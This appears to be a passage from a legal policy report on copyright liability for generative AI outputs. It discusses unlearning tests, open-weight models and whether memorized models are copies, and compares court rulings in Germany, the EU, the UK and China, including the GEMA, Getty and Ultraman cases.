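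In one example, researchers asked for the new number of a Polish bus route formerly numbered 666. Three models, each treated with a different method, gave irrelevant answers in the standard test. When the researchers drew 64 answers from each model, each produced the correct number, 669, at least once.

A comparison model retrained without the articles also gave the bus number, 669, in one of its 64 answers, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model remembered anything. Copyright also doesn't protect facts such as a bus number, and a model is far less likely to produce a long passage of a novel by luck. The study is therefore better evidence about forgotten facts than about copied prose.

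The general problem still applies to copying, because small probabilities add up over many answers. If a model reproduces a passage in 1% of its answers to some question, the chance that at least one of 64 answers contains it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. A popular service may answer similar questions thousands of times a day.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also built a stronger method. It repeatedly prompts the model during unlearning, collects the answers that leak the most, and trains the model against those too. On the question-and-answer benchmark, this cut leakage to almost zero, even over 128 answers. On the news articles, it beat the other methods at most, but not all, of the answer counts tested. Unlearning is improving, but a provider couldn't yet promise a court that a work is gone from its model.

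The evidence is even thinner for visual artists and studios. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* notes that current evaluations don't check whether unlearning reduces the imitation of style. A model might stop reproducing a novel's text but still write recognizable scenes with the novel's characters. Unlearning can also damage a model's other abilities in unexpected ways, according to Lemley and Cooper.

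### Models that anyone can download

These measures work only if the provider controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control on release. It can't filter the outputs of copies that other people run or replace those copies with a retrained version, and it may not know who has them. Users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by training it further. If a safe harbor required removal on notice, the developer could not comply for any copy already downloaded.

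One solution is to limit the developer's duties to the time before release, when it would remove duplicates and reported works from the training data and test the model for memorization. Most of the duties Lin and Guan propose for developers would fit. But testing takes a lot of computing. Lemley and Cooper report that their research group used over a year of processor time to test Llama models on about 0.1% of the books in Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 pirated books. New methods also keep revealing memorized text that older ones missed, so a model could pass every test at release and fail a new one a year later. A fair rule would judge the developer by the tests available at release, and a rightsholder who found memorized text afterwards would have to wait for the next version.

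Lawmakers could instead put the duties on whoever deploys the model, as Lin and Guan propose for filters and complaints. This would cover most commercial services, but not someone who runs the model on a home computer, because there is no service to notify.

The remaining option is to give open-weight developers no protection. They would still face less liability for outputs than this suggests, because the user's computer makes the picture, so it is hard to say that the developer made the copy, and *Cox* limits contributory liability. Lee and colleagues had considered a stricter outcome, in which courts hold that a developer who mixed infringing and lawful material can't use the difficulty of removal as an excuse. Open models would then be "extremely risky," and developers would probably train them only on licensed and public-domain works, or with very conservative methods. *Cox* makes that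 outcome less likely, at least where the claim rests only on what users generate.

Combining duties on deployers with modest checks before release seems the most sensible of these options, because it would require each company to do only what it can. None of the options would fully cover private users.

### When the model itself is a copy

Open-weight developers also face a risk that doesn't depend on what users generate, because a model that has memorized a novel may itself count as a copy of the novel. German and English courts have reached opposite conclusions on this, and US courts have not yet decided it.

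US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed," meaning stable enough that people can perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate it for more than a moment. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to apply this definition functionally and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. Under that reading, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book but, as far as current tests show, not of *Sandman Slim*.

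The hard cases are works that a model reproduces at most once in a thousand attempts. Lemley and Cooper think the model probably doesn't contain copies of these works in the legal sense, because it stores ingredients that only sometimes combine into the work. They compare this with Microsoft Word, which can produce any novel if someone types it in but doesn't contain every novel. They admit the comparison is imperfect. For similar books that a model had not trained on, the chance of generating a given passage was at most about one in 10 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance is strong evidence of memorization.

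Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) reject this approach in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. They argue that extracting a work from a model doesn't prove that the model holds a copy, because the user starts the process, chooses the prompt and may supply much of the information. Lemley and Cooper reply that the prompt affects whether memorized text comes out, not whether it was already in the model, and that careful experiments rule out the prompt as its source. Their reply is convincing on the technical point when a short prompt yields a whole book, but it doesn't settle whether text that nobody ever sees should matter legally. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

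A safe harbor for outputs would not resolve claims over the model itself. If the model contains a copy, that copy is infringing unless a defense applies, even if the model never outputs it. A provider with a perfect filter could owe nothing for its outputs and still face a claim over the model. Every download of an open-weight model would make another copy, so its developer could owe more than a company that keeps its model private. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for that difference.

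A court could also order the model destroyed. According to Lee and colleagues, this remedy might apply even to a model that is not a copy, because the statute covers articles "by means of which" someone may make infringing copies.

Notices could also increase a provider's legal risk. When a rightsholder reports an infringing output by showing that a simple prompt returns a long passage of their work, they also produce evidence that the model contains a copy. A provider might hesitate to encourage such reports unless the safe harbor also covered the model.

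Existing defenses might help. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a memorized copy could be fair use for much the same reasons as training, especially if it never reaches users. They also suggest that courts could treat a copy as too trivial to infringe if strong safeguards make it practically inaccessible. That would reward developers for good filters, but it would extend current doctrine and be of little use to open-weight developers.

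They would prefer that Congress delete the word "reproduced" from the definition of fixation. Only copies that people can perceive, or that someone communicates to them, would then count. A model's hidden copies would be lawful, while an output that closely matched a protected work could still infringe. But they hesitate to recommend reopening the Copyright Act because they fear lobbying would make the law worse.

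Courts could reach a similar result by analogy with streaming. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that data a computer stores for only a few seconds while passing it along is not a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper would extend that reasoning to anything a system stores only in order to generate something else. But a model's weights, unlike streaming data, last as long as anyone keeps the file.

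## How do the EU, the UK and China treat providers of infringing outputs?

The European Union, the UK and China all have safe harbors, broadly similar to Section 512(c), for companies that store material their users supply. When a model generates the infringing material, courts have mostly applied ordinary copyright law instead, and they disagree about how much a provider's precautions should count.

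### The EU's hosting exemption

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, shields a company from liability for storing information provided by a user, as long as the company doesn't know that the information is illegal and, once it finds out, quickly removes it or blocks access. A notice counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful company to see the illegality without detailed legal analysis. Courts can still order the company to end an infringement.

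If a user posts a picture generated by a chatbot on a social network, the network is still an ordinary host. Large sharing platforms such as YouTube have stricter copyright duties. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, they must try to obtain licenses, remove works on notice and make their best efforts to keep those works from reappearing.

A platform can also lose the exemption by getting too involved with what it hosts. In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on gambling advertisements in YouTube videos. Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice delivered its judgment in case concerning Google's liability* reports that Google cannot rely on the exemption for videos it reviewed under its partnership program. Newman (2026), in *Google’s commercial partnership review may void YouTube liability shield, ECJ says*, writes more cautiously that Google "may not" be able to.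 An AI company that selects users' pictures for a gallery and shares revenue with their makers could lose the exemption for the same reason.

Feng argues in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* that Article 6 doesn't directly apply to the chatbot's answer, because the user neither provides the answer nor asks the company to store it. The DSA's preamble supports this reading. It denies protection when the information comes from the provider itself, or when the provider's active role gives it knowledge of the information or control over it.

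There are some arguments for treating chatbots as hosts. They store a lot of material that users provide, such as prompts, uploaded files and customized versions of the chatbot. They also increasingly work like search engines, which some scholars would classify as hosts. But a service can host an uploaded file and still be the author of its own summary of that file. ChatGPT also faces new duties under the DSA, which Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules* discusses, but these do little to show that its outputs qualify for the DSA's liability exemption. The duties and the exemption are separate, so a company can owe the duties without getting the exemption for everything on its service.

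The policy argument for protecting providers is stronger than the textual one. Feng would treat them like hosts under German tort law, even though Article 6 doesn't cover them. A company that offers an AI system to the public would normally have to act only after a rightsholder or a trusted third party reported a specific infringement. Riskier applications might require active monitoring. Companies that only supply models to other businesses, or release them openly, would not have to filter outputs.

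Feng's argument has a precedent in Germany. The Federal Court of Justice treats a search engine as directly responsible for its autocomplete suggestions, but people generally cannot demand that it stop showing a suggestion until it has learned of the violation. Feng's premise that providers "do not actively generate" the output, because the AI system does, is weaker, and a German court has since rejected a similar argument.

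### GEMA's two wins in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible for the results.

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible for infringement because it had selected the training data, determined the system's architecture, and built and operated the system, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*. The court reasoned that the user's prompt merely triggered the process. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court found infringement both in the outputs and in the model. It granted an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information, and left the amount of damages for later.

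The court recognized that a developer can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but it still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. Conventus Law suggests that complying may take a mix of output filters, internal rules, licenses and retraining.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal went to the Munich Higher Regional Court and was still open in August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described GEMA's next win.

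That case was against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs from text prompts, and concerned six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young." Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the training recordings were copied from YouTube by bypassing its technical protection. On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims. It ordered Suno to disclose its revenue from the infringement and to pay damages, which the court has yet to set, according to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026).

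The judges again held the provider responsible for the outputs. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the court saw Suno as the main creator because fairly simple prompts repeatedly produced songs identical or very similar to the originals. Under this reasoning, a court might decide differently if a user worked hard to extract a song or uploaded most of it. But The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that the court also relied on Suno's choice of training data and model design, which don't depend on what the user types.

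The same chamber of one regional court heard both cases, so the two rulings carry less weight than rulings from two separate courts would. But another Munich ruling reached a similar conclusion. The Context's *A German court ruled Google liable for what its AI Overviews say* (2026) reports that the Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in the AI summaries above its search results. The court considered the summaries Google's own statements and refused to apply the protection that search engines normally get. That case was about false statements, but a provider that can't claim to be an intermediary for a false summary would probably have trouble claiming to be one for a copied song.

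### *Like Company v. Google*

The EU's Court of Justice could override these German rulings, and it is now considering its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over answers from the chatbot Gemini, which can draw on web pages it retrieves. The claim relies on a right related to copyright that lets press publishers control the online use of their articles.

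*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's example. One of the publisher's websites reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarize the article, it described a pool 25 meters long and 15 meters wide, along with critics' objections, none of which was in the article.

On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, published an opinion on the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarizes it. In Szpunar's view, the right protects the way an article is written and not the facts it reports. An answer can infringe in two ways:

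- The chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall.
- The answer recognizably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that the user no longer needs to read the original.

According to Rijo, the dolphin summary probably fails this test. Rijo also notes that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly agree to this use.

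Szpunar's view of who is responsible matters more for a safe harbor. He would hold the provider liable for infringing answers if infringement is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter infringement credibly and effectively. The second condition resembles the court's 2021 test for YouTube and the file-hosting service Uploaded, under which a platform infringes if it knows in general that users share pirated works and fails to take suitable measures against this.

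If the judges agree, providers with good safeguards could escape liability for the occasional infringing answer. That would be fairly close to the safe harbor Henderson and colleagues proposed for the United States, except that a court would have created it. But the exception for business models could remove much of this protection. A chatbot that answers news questions by retrieving articles may routinely reuse them, and if it does, filters would not protect its provider from liability.

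The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating. It also covers only one kind of output. Gemini had presumably retrieved the dolphin article from the web, whereas the lyrics in GEMA's case against OpenAI came from the model's memory. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urged the judges to be cautious because they considered the Hungarian court's questions problematic.

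### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how they can do so. Two of the five measures in the code's copyright chapter concern outputs and complaints.

Developers that sign must use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way. Their terms must also ban infringing uses. For open-weight models, developers can instead warn users in the documentation that such uses are banned. The safeguard requirement applies even if another company builds the final product.

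Signatories must also name a contact for rightsholders and let them submit complaints electronically. They promise to handle well-supported complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. This is much looser than notice and takedown, because the complaints concern breaches of the code, there is no fixed deadline, and the code doesn't require signatories to block a reported work.

Signing the code helps a developer show regulators that it complies with the AI Act, but a rightsholder can still bring a copyright claim over the outputs. Feng adds that even if a company follows such a code, a court may decide that the circumstances called for more care. The code's measures could still be useful evidence of good safeguards if the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's test.

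### The UK: a claim that Getty dropped

The best-known British case gives little guidance on infringing outputs. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, over its training and its outputs. During the trial, Getty dropped the copyright claims over training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. It also dropped those over outputs. Stability had by then blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images, so Getty already had much of what it could have won.

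The High Court therefore never decided whether Stability or its users would be liable for a copied photograph. Its judgment of November 4, 2025 dealt mainly with the model. Getty argued that Stability had imported an infringing copy into the UK by making Stable Diffusion available there. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion wasn't one because it did not store Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. The Munich court's finding that Suno's model had memorized songs directly contradicts her ruling, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

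Getty did win a small part of its trademark claim, because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's watermarks on pictures. Stability blamed the users, but Smith held the company responsible because it controlled the model's training data. The finding doesn't automatically apply to copyright, but it suggests that a British judge may be skeptical of a provider that blames the user's prompt.

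Such a provider would be fairly exposed to liability under UK copyright law. A company infringes if it copies a work or authorizes someone else to, even if it doesn't know it is infringing. In 1988 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that the electronics company Amstrad had not authorized home taping by selling a double cassette deck, because it gave buyers the ability to copy but not the permission. An AI provider could try the same argument, but Amstrad's customers copied on their own machines, while an image service makes the picture on the provider's computers. The hosting exemption that the UK kept after leaving the EU is unlikely to help, since it also covers only information that users provide.

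### China: two Ultraman cases

Chinese courts have ruled on infringing outputs in two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The same Chinese licensee brought and won both, but the courts disagreed about why the AI company was liable. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang et al., 2026) compares the two cases.

In the Guangzhou case, the defendant ran a website with a chatbot and an image generator that ran on another company's model. Users who typed prompts about Ultraman got pictures substantially similar to the character. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that the defendant had infringed by generating them. The court did not consider what the defendant knew, how much it controlled the model or what part the user had played.

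The court considered fault only in deciding damages. It drew the company's duty of care largely from China's 2023 rules on generative AI, and it faulted the company for having no complaint channel, not warning users about infringement and not labeling its pictures as AI-made. It awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and ordered the company to filter prompts so that ordinary requests about Ultraman no longer produced infringing pictures. The licensee also asked for Ultraman to be removed from the training data, but the court refused because the company had not trained the model.

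Users did more in the Hangzhou case, where they uploaded pictures of Ultraman to the defendant's platform and used them to train LoRA models, small add-ons that teach an image generator to draw a particular character. Other users could then generate images of Ultraman with these add-ons. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had not infringed directly, because its users had supplied the pictures and decided what to generate and share.

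The court then considered whether the platform was at fault for helping them. It held that a provider has no general duty to screen everything in advance but must take reasonable care. How much care depends on the type of service, how famous the work is, how obvious the infringement is, how widely it could spread, how the platform makes money, and what precautions it took. The platform had done too little to protect such a well-known character, so the court held it liable for contributory infringement.

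The court ordered the platform to stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,100), but refused to make it delete every Ultraman image because users might be studying the pictures privately or have a license. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment in December 2024.

Different facts may explain much of the split between the Guangzhou and Hangzhou rulings. In Guangzhou, a short prompt was enough to produce Ultraman, while in Hangzhou, users supplied the character themselves. A court could consistently find that the first company made the picture and the second helped users make it. But the Guangzhou court did not limit its reasoning in this way, and Chinese judgments don't set binding precedent.

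The damages were also small. The larger award was less than a twentieth of what the *Cox* jury awarded for each work. An order to filter outputs may well cost a Chinese provider more than the damages.

### Does acting promptly on a notice protect the provider?

The EU, the UK and China generally protect providers from liability for infringing pictures that users upload, although large platforms in the EU must also try to keep reported works from being uploaded again. None of the three reliably protects a provider whose own model generates the infringing picture.

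The law is least settled in the EU. Under the Munich rulings, a provider that blocks a song the day GEMA complains has still infringed by producing it earlier and can owe damages. Under Szpunar's test, a quick response would count in the provider's favor, but a provider that did nothing until someone complained would have trouble showing that its measures were effective.

In the UK, no rule protects a provider that acts quickly, but acting quickly can still help. Getty dropped its claim over outputs partly because Stability had blocked the prompts at issue. Another rightsholder might still have sought damages for images generated before the block.

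Of the three, China comes closest to offering a safe harbor, at least under the Hangzhou approach, where a provider that takes reasonable care is not liable. That care includes responding to notices, but for a character as famous as Ultraman, the court expected the provider to take precautions before anyone complained. Under the Guangzhou approach, responding quickly might reduce the damages, but the provider would still have infringed and could still be ordered to filter.
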